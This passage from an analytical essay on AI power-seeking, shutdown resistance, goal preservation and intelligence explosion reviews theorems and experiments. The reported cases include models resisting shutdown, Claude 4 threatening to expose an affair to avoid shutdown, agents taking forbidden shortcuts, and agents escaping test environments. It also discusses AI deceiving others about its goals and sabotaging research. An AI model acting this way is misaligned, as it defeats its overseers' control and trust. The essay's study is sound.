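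| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on for B |

Shutting down is best in two of the six permutations. Any three different rewards would give the same count. If staying on led to a choice of 99 outcomes instead of two, shutting down would be best in only one in every hundred permutations.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version that allows for chance events and for agents that end up cycling between states. Their result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over the long run, so it matters where the agents end up but not how long they take to get there. An agent that maximised only the reward from its next step would not tend to avoid shutdown.

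They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring system.

The original proof showed that at least half of the permutations favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters for a small environment with three alternatives to shutdown, and showed that the tendency grows stronger as the number of alternatives increases.

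Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and only agents that act optimally, which even superhuman game-playing programs rarely do. They describe one environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They also give no formal account of when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power away from others.

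### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad raises three objections to using this theorem as an argument that AI will disempower humanity. One is that the theorem supports a different conclusion, because seeking power in the sense that Turner and colleagues define need not harm anyone. For example, an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense by avoiding shutdown, since it could save more whales by staying on.

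Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that keeping options open may not require this. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with. This objection succeeds against the theorem, which does not include people. It is less persuasive against the broader argument, because an agent that resists shutdown is already in conflict, however minor, with whoever wants to shut it down.

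Thorstad next objects that if the theorem does identify a threat, engineers could easily remove it. Suppose they replaced the shutdown state with a network of harmless states that he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely between the states, each of which corresponds to an internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 98 states and staying outside led to only two outcomes, the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 98 per cent of permutations. The same reasoning used to predict that agents would resist shutdown would then imply that almost all of them would enter Dreamland voluntarily.

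A defender could accept this conclusion, but then teaching AI systems about Dreamland would solve the problem. Alternatively, the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, and would treat entering it like shutting down. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second reply, but points out that it gives up the method of counting outcomes that the theorem relies on.

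The second reply is still the better one. A paperclip maximiser would gain nothing from 98 ways of counting sheep, because none of them produces a paperclip. But this reply depends on knowing that the agent cares about something outside Dreamland. The argument for power-seeking then becomes that AI systems will have goals about the outside world, and that staying switched on will help achieve them. This is plausible for systems that people build to do useful work, but Turner and colleagues did not prove it.

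Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by permuting its values. An agent that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to A and 1 to B will shut down. Four of the six permutations of its values would make an agent stay on, but they describe other possible agents. They would matter if this agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have valued these the other way round. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

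This is Thorstad's strongest objection. Engineers know less about how training shapes an AI system's values than parents know about raising a child, so those values could go wrong in ways that a person's rarely do. But there is no reason to think they would go wrong by random permutation. Turner and colleagues note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why AI systems might treat human intervention as a cost, adds that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise their reward.

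### When unknown goals predict behaviour

Gallow also found that an agent with random desires would be biased towards certain kinds of choice, including choices that leave it more options later. This bias makes such choices more likely but does not guarantee them. According to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think that seeking power is one of them.

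Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He considers an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is unknown. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent favours, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He measures the agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

Suppose one option would let an agent bring about every lottery that another option would, and some more. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose the first option. If the first option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it.

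Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, which has much the same result as being destroyed, or do something else. Free information also gives an agent more power, because it can use the information or ignore it.

Gallow warns that such results can be trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any downside, it is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that his results also show that agents would take risks to gain power. If an option expands an agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the chance to take it.

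In practice, few options give an agent everything that the alternatives do. Someone who moves to Geneva for a better salary gives up living in Lima. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two abilities:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
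- It can raise the probability of one outcome to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each.

An agent that is easy to please might give utility 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, but only ⅚ if it makes one of the good outcomes more likely. An agent that is hard to please might give utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. Its expected utility is ⅓ if it rules out a bad outcome and ½ if it makes the good one more likely. The two agents would choose different abilities, so we can't say which ability confers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

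This problem largely disappears when one option is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to try. In a world of many powerful agents that keep one another in check, instrumental convergence may predict relatively little.

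Power in Tarsney's sense is not always competitive. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any restaurant that another suggested, each would have complete power over where they ate. Power becomes competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

### Goals from training and the chance of decisive power

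Turner and Tadepalli extended the earlier theorem to systems that learn and need not act optimally. Their result covers "retargetable" systems, which a change of objective can redirect towards different outcomes. But it is still based on a count of possible objectives and doesn't account for which of them training is likely to produce. Any forecast about AI systems has to take training into account, because developers choose what to train them to do.

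Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to include training in the model. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assume that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to perform optimally during training. These reward functions can differ in any way in situations that never came up in training. For each one that favours shutdown in a new situation, an equally likely one favours some other option, so the system is less likely to shut down when it has more options.

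Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if it has never come across one. AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

He is right about this, but general lessons can also be harmful. Companies want AI agents that can complete long projects and get around obstacles without help, and they train agents by rewarding results. An agent that learned to collect access, information and computing power whenever it could might earn more reward across many tasks, unless its developers noticed and penalised the habit. Training could therefore produce ambitious goals and power-seeking habits more often than random selection would. No theorem shows that it does, and developers also train their systems to behave well.

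Thorstad accepts that training will produce some undesirable goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests when keys were plentiful. But he thinks such examples involve very simple systems and fall far short of catastrophe. An undesirable goal could be as mild as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Language models also understand morality much better than that agent did. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about a monstrous way to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave good moral reasons.

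That answer shows the model can identify what people consider wrong, which makes some misunderstandings less likely. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do given the opportunity, since the amoralist professor of ethics could have given the same answer.

An agent close to decisive power would also be in a different position from any human. A bank robber risks prison for a limited sum, and even the richest person depends on other people's cooperation. For an agent with no serious rivals and easy access to vast resources, seizing control might take little effort or risk and bring enormous gains. A mild concern for people that prevents minor wrongdoing might not stop the agent from seizing control.

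Thorstad could answer that he would refuse to rob the bank even if he were certain to get away with it. That restraint would come from his values, so an agent in the same position would need values at least as reliable as his. Its earlier conduct might not show whether it had such values. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would turn against people as soon as it expected to achieve more by doing so.

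### Experiments on shutdown and forbidden shortcuts

No existing AI system is close to decisive power, but researchers can test whether current systems resist shutdown or break rules to reach their goals. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that he considers the most comprehensive on shutdown resistance.

They gave thirteen AI models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

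In this version of the experiment, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and 0 in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but only 2 per cent of the time when told that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

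Google DeepMind's interpretability team then told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to request problems, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when the team told them they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more strongly after learning this. The models had probably been trying to finish their task under unclear instructions.

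Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent prefers, because the agent may care about obeying or may take the request as a sign that it is about to do harm. He compares such an agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when he tells it to. His reply works only if the agent already gives some weight to what people want.

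Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter and colleagues' results that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The models were not about to cause serious harm, the researchers tested only one task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed it. The last two are good reasons to doubt that resistance is widespread. The first is weaker, because no responsible researcher would run an experiment in which a model could cause a catastrophe.

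In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. But a model in such a contrived story may be playing the role the story suggests.

To reduce that problem, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic, lower-stakes computing tasks. In one, the model had to save an AI training run before a cost limit ended it. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited, such as interfering with the cost limit. The researchers ran each model on each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total.

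The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not complete the task, which is about 33 more cases in 210 runs.

The models broke the rules more often when they could not otherwise succeed, which is what instrumental reasoning would produce. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not infer a cause from this behaviour. The models may have planned to break the rules, or training may have taught them to put finishing a task ahead of other instructions. In either case, the goal came from the task. In most runs, the models followed the official procedure or failed without taking the shortcut.

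In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated an incident in OpenAI's own testing involving more than 1,200 AI agents whose tasks had turned out to be impossible to complete legitimately. The agents worked together to cheat, and hundreds of them broke out of their test environment and attacked another company's systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents often sought things such as better internet access because these might be generally useful, without a specific plan for using them.

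This is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted than a model that keeps solving mathematics problems, because the agents gathered general-purpose means before they knew how they would use them. It is good evidence that some current agents seek power to a degree that harms others, though they were pursuing success on their tests, not control over people. Some agents gave up their own working environments to help the rest. This fits Bostrom's point that a software agent may care more about its goal than about the survival of any one copy, but a drive for individual survival would not explain it.

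## Whether an agent would choose to change itself

A software agent that cares more about its goal than about any one copy of itself might be willing to replace itself with something better at reaching that goal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses another kind of self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the research produces better AI systems. That process doesn't require any AI to want to change, because the people running the research can decide to build each new system. Whether an agent would choose to alter itself depends on what it wants and which part of itself it would alter.

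### More capability, unchanged goals

An agent is more likely to reach its final goal if it becomes better at planning, and also if it keeps that goal. Omohundro and Bostrom therefore expected a maximiser to try to improve its abilities but resist any change to its final goals.

An article on the forum LessWrong, *preference stability*, illustrates the point with Gandhi, who is offered a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then kill people, which he now thinks would be bad, even though he would approve of the killings afterwards. Häggström's paperclip maximiser rejected the goal of preserving ecosystems for the same reason. The article adds that a less advanced agent might not understand which changes would alter its goals, so it could make such a change by mistake.

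If this reasoning is right, an AI system with bad goals would not correct them as it became more intelligent. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of a serial killer, who would not necessarily become kinder by becoming cleverer and more disciplined.

An agent's desire for greater ability also has limits. An agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and thinking takes time and energy. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. He expects an agent to value intelligence very highly at least when its goals are nearly unlimited and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

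Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has an instrumental reason to pursue it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. But if Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill, he still opposes killing when he decides whether to take it, and he can compare swallowing it with refusing it. An agent that always chooses the act that best serves its present goals will refuse, whether or not accepting would be irrational. The argument is more persuasive about goals that drift without anyone deciding to change them, as people's often do.

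### How an agent judges its future self

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found that it holds for only some of the three kinds of agent they compared. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step.

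- A hedonistic agent scores each future situation with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and correctly predicts how the altered version of itself would act.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that earns rewards between 0 and 1 for legal moves and victories. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a command setting its utility to 1 for ever, whatever happens on the board. Suppose that it would earn an average reward of 0.6 if it kept trying to win, and 0.1 if it stopped caring. The three agents would then value the command differently:

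| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself maximum utility by changing its utility function. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself and might do serious damage by accident. A realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will only turn itself into agents that also act optimally by its original utility function. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent that changes itself only for a definite gain would leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues' result for realistic agents also covers those that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

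Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its present utility function. Harmless here means harmless according to the utility function the agent started with. If its designers got that function wrong and tried to correct it, such an agent would resist. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent would have a reason to stop the learning. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so such an agent playing chess might still tamper with the chess program to make it report victories that never happened.

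Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". Omohundro predicted that AI systems will guard their goals. Their theorem describes what engineers would have to build, or training would have to produce, for his prediction to come true, but it doesn't show that this will happen.

### Goals that others can see

The theorem also assumes that the agent's surroundings do not react when it changes itself, so nobody can notice that it has new goals and treat it differently. Without this assumption, an agent can sometimes serve its current goals by partly giving them up.

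Bostrom gives four reasons an agent might have to change its final goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others check that it had done so, to win their trust. It might want to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its utility function might not justify the storage it takes up, because it applies to situations that will almost never arise.

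People sometimes choose to change their own values, as Gandhi's pill would change his. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become a person who loves in that way, or to experience being a parent, in which case the change serves a goal they have now.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the point about trust. They expect an agent to change its utility function mainly when it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. Their basic example is a game between an AI and a player called Alice.

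Suppose an AI that values only paperclips asks to borrow Alice's wire-bending machine, which it could use to make 100 paperclips. It promises to pay her £20 afterwards, though paying would leave it with less wire and only 80 paperclips. Lending the machine costs Alice £10 in wear. She sees that once the AI has the machine, it will make more paperclips by not paying, so she refuses and it makes none.

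Now suppose the AI first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips, and lets Alice inspect the result.

| What happens | Paperclips | Alice's gain | AI's utility after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice refuses | 0 | £0 | 0 |
| Alice lends, AI pays | 80 | £10 | 80 |
| Alice lends, AI doesn't pay | 100 | −£10 | 50 |

The AI now prefers to pay, so Alice lends it the machine. It ends up with 80 paperclips instead of none, so the rewrite was better by its *old* utility function. Similarly, an agent that visibly values revenge can deter attackers even if retaliating would leave it worse off, much as a known hot temper may protect a person.

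The AI would do even better by fooling Alice and keeping all 100 paperclips. Alice gains £10 if the rewrite is real and loses £10 if it is fake, so she should lend the machine only if she thinks the rewrite is probably real. If a real rewrite always convinces her and a fake one does so with probability f, the AI can expect 80 paperclips from honesty and 100 × f from fraud, so it will cheat if f is above 0.8. Miller and colleagues therefore expect agents to put effort into making their code easy to check. They also worry about a hidden virus that would later restore the old goals.

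A reputation for honesty could make some of these changes unnecessary, but Miller and colleagues think it would be a weaker safeguard for AI systems than for people. An AI caught cheating could win back trust by rewriting its goals, so it would have less to lose from being caught.

Changing one's goals can also go badly wrong. For example, two agents might have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly hates any share below $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents give themselves this preference, both get nothing. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by agreeing to value both products equally. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks will outweigh the lost paperclips.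 The former paperclip maximiser accepted each change for good reasons, but it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in the first change a rule against any later change that its original goal would oppose.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, because an agent's intelligence would influence which goals it ended up with. They distinguish a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment, from a weak version, in which each combination is possible in *some* environment. Their cases count only against the strong version, and Bostrom's claim was about what is possible. They accept that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals for anyone.

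Such an AI might, however, have bound itself earlier. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip maximiser gives weight to its programmers' wishes while they can still switch it off, so by the time it could turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. This would work in practice only if people could verify an AI system's goals, which nobody can yet do reliably for large neural networks.

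### Whether an agent could trust its successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that if people should fear a more capable AI because they can't be sure it shares their goals, then an AI should fear more capable AIs, including its own successors, for the same reason.

Salib imagines a system, AI1, that is considering whether to build a better one, AI2. If AI1's goal is to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, an AI2 with a copy of that goal will want to maximise the paperclips that AI2 makes, so AI1 will have created a rival. AI1 could instead train AI2 on the same reward signal that trained AI1, but AI2 might still learn a different goal. For example, AI1 may have come to value bending metal into paperclips because bending earned it rewards, while AI2 might find that casting them is faster and come to value casting. AI1 would regard this as a disaster,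 even though AI2 would make more paperclips.

AI1 can't avoid the problem by retraining itself instead of building a successor. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib (petersalib) pointed out that the retrained system would want to keep its new goals.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can align what they build. Most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved the alignment problem. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems can influence it.

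One reply is that some improvements hardly affect an agent's goals. An agent could run on faster hardware, copy itself or, as Everitt and colleagues note, save computing time while behaving essentially as before. Salib answers that large groups of copies may do things that none of them intended, and that a mind running thousands of times faster might develop different priorities. These reasons for care are much weaker than his reasons for not training a new system.

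A maximiser also doesn't need a guarantee that its successor will share its goal. Suppose AI1 expects to make 10 million paperclips by itself, 100 million with a successor that shares its goal, and none with one that doesn't. It should build the successor if the chance that it will share the goal is above 10 per cent. If AI1's developers are about to replace it with a newer model, it has less to lose. Salib observes that people tend to stop running obsolete models, and infers that AI systems would want to hold back human research. The same fact could give AI1 a reason to gamble on a successor before it is replaced.

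Competition could also push AI systems to improve themselves. Each might prefer that none of them did, yet go ahead for fear that a rival would. Salib thinks they could avoid such a race more easily than people can, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their code. He adds that they might sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs. His argument is therefore a reason to expect slower self-improvement, but it is not entirely reassuring, since the delay could come partly from AI systems working against people. A single system that chose to improve itself could also start the process, and systems that care little about keeping their goals have less reason to wait.

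If AI1 could align its successor, Salib's objection would no longer apply. He replies that this would be good news, because if alignment is easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too. But AI1's alignment problem might be easier than ours. Its goal could be much simpler than human values, and it could run experiments on copies of itself. An AI system might therefore learn to pass its goals on to a successor before people learn to align AI with human values.

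### Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

An agent would not have to gamble on a rewrite if it could prove that the rewrite served its goals. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such an agent, a theoretical program that runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms describing the machine's hardware, code and rewards, and what it knows about its environment. The machine switches to new code only after proving that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping its current code.

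If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching, so a rewrite passes the test only if waiting for a better one would not be worth more. The machine need not calculate exact utilities. For instance, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change. It can rewrite anything, including the proof searcher and the utility function, but it must prove that a new utility function is better by the standard of the old one. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent also judges changes to itself by its current utility function.

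The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the demand for proof makes the machine pass up some rewrites that would help it. A contributor to an online discussion, *AI reflection problem*, complained that the machine couldn't even tentatively justify using RSA encryption without a proof that nobody could break it.

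A further obstacle concerns self-trust. An agent can't check in advance every conclusion that a more intelligent successor will reach. It needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, limits when a formal system can give such an assurance about itself:

If a system proves "if I can prove φ, then φ is true", then it can prove φ.

If a system could prove that its own reasoning is always sound, it could prove that if it can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that its own reasoning is always sound, or that the reasoning of a successor with the same or stronger axioms is. It may be able to prove this for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would need weaker axioms than the last.

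The problem arises even before a machine builds a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering whether to rewrite its code cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound, and suggests restricting which parts of the code it may rewrite. According to the contributor who raised the RSA example, Schmidhuber's machine avoids some of this difficulty by comparing new code directly with old. But it might then accept a design as a rewrite of itself and reject the same design as a separate machine.

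Agents that accept less than proof may avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs and do not always know whether they know something, and shows that Löb's theorem can't be derived in the logic they use. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that makes revisable estimates could plausibly trust itself. Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties when they changed themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch some first results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

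Löb's theorem thus rules out one kind of certainty, but it doesn't stop an agent from changing itself. People take courses in statistics to improve their reasoning without first proving that it is sound. Researchers already run coding agents that edit their own code, and use scores on programming tests to choose which versions to develop further. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) found that an agent's test score does not reliably match its potential for further self-improvement. Researchers set these agents to edit themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent would choose.

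In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes bringing back proofs by requiring one with each modification. Progress in software verification and language models may make this practical. The approach could work well for properties that engineers can state exactly, such as never deleting a certain file, but it is much harder to state exactly what it would mean for a neural network to keep the same goals.

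If an agent cannot prove that its rewrites preserve its goals, even small risks add up. If each rewrite had a 99 per cent chance of leaving the goals intact, independently of the others, the goals would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites. An agent might try hard to preserve its goals and still, after many rewrites, produce a superintelligence that did not share them.

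## Whether self-improvement would compound into an intelligence explosion

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on each generation of AI systems being better at AI research than the last, by enough to keep progress speeding up. The systems do not need to maximise utility or have their own motive to change.

### Good's and Chalmers's arguments

Good made his argument in a few sentences. With the assumptions filled in, it has five steps:

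1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be a better designer than any person.
3. People designed this machine, so a better designer can design a better machine.
4. The better machine can design one that is better still, and so on.
5. Machines will therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 3 unstated, but the argument needs it because a machine might outdo every human designer without being able to improve on itself. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because the improvements might shrink. If each machine is 10 per cent better than the last, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as good as the first machine. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, no machine will be more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

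The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at the human level, "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for anything as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
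3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as writing better programs. Reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't get a much more intelligent child by putting in more effort. For the third premise he relied on a "proportionality thesis", which rules out the series of shrinking gains by holding that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

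Chalmers thought the gains might even grow. The difference in ability between Alan Turing and an ordinary person is fairly small on the scale he had in mind, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. This example is weak support for the thesis because it compares people within a narrow range of ability, before anyone had found the ideas that Turing found. The thesis has to hold over many generations of machines, which would use up the easier ideas.

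Chalmers made all three premises conditional on the absence of obstacles such as a disaster, a decision to stop, or AI systems that aren't inclined to build anything better. He also used "soon" loosely, to mean decades, so his argument could succeed without anything as sudden as the explosion Good described.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists who study innovation have a simple way to work out whether such a loop speeds up. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The software's performance is the amount of research it can do on those computers in a month, so research effort is proportional to performance. Let r be the number of times performance doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once.

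To double performance, the systems must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of performance therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the software now works twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take the following times in months:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All doublings together |
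|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | About 41 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | No limit |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls over time. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. The growth rate rises only when r is above 1.

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.707 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Growth can't actually become infinite, so the model's assumptions must fail by month 41. The nineteenth doubling would take less than a day, which is far too short to train and test a large AI system, so some other limit would have slowed growth well before then.

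Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect growth in any finite system to level off, following an S-shaped curve. But performance could rise a lot, and quickly, before then. If r stayed at 2 for only six doublings, performance would rise 64-fold in about three years, compared with six years at a steady pace.

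### Whether improvements become too hard to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that the hypothesis makes an extraordinary claim about growth and that its defenders have given far too little evidence for it. One reason he gives for doubting it is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of transistors on computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

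That is good evidence of diminishing returns, but r can be well above 1 even when returns diminish. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured spending, which also pays for equipment, so the figure for researchers' labour alone would be lower. Chip-making still didn't explode, because better chips don't do the work of chip designers and companies had to hire the extra designers. If AI systems did all the research, better software would supply the extra researchers.

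Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. The chess gains look linear partly because ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a system has become at AI research, which is what the argument depends on. Thorstad's stronger point is that defenders must show that growth would keep accelerating for a long time, not merely that it could start to accelerate.

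Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's formula for a system that improves itself:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, as it does in the growth model when r is 0.5.

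Benthall then asks how recalcitrant prediction is, since an agent has to predict things to achieve almost anything. He considers an agent that starts with some prior beliefs and revises them by Bayes' theorem as data arrive. It could improve its predictions in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but not more accurately than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
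- It could start with better prior beliefs, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

He concludes that an agent can't improve its predictions much by rewriting its own code, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

This is a sound objection to the idea that a program could become superintelligent alone in a sealed computer. It applies less to AI companies, which keep buying hardware and collecting data. Benthall's limits could also be far above human ability. No system can do better than perfect calculation, but people fall so far short of it that a machine could improve on them enormously before the limit mattered.

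### Estimates of r

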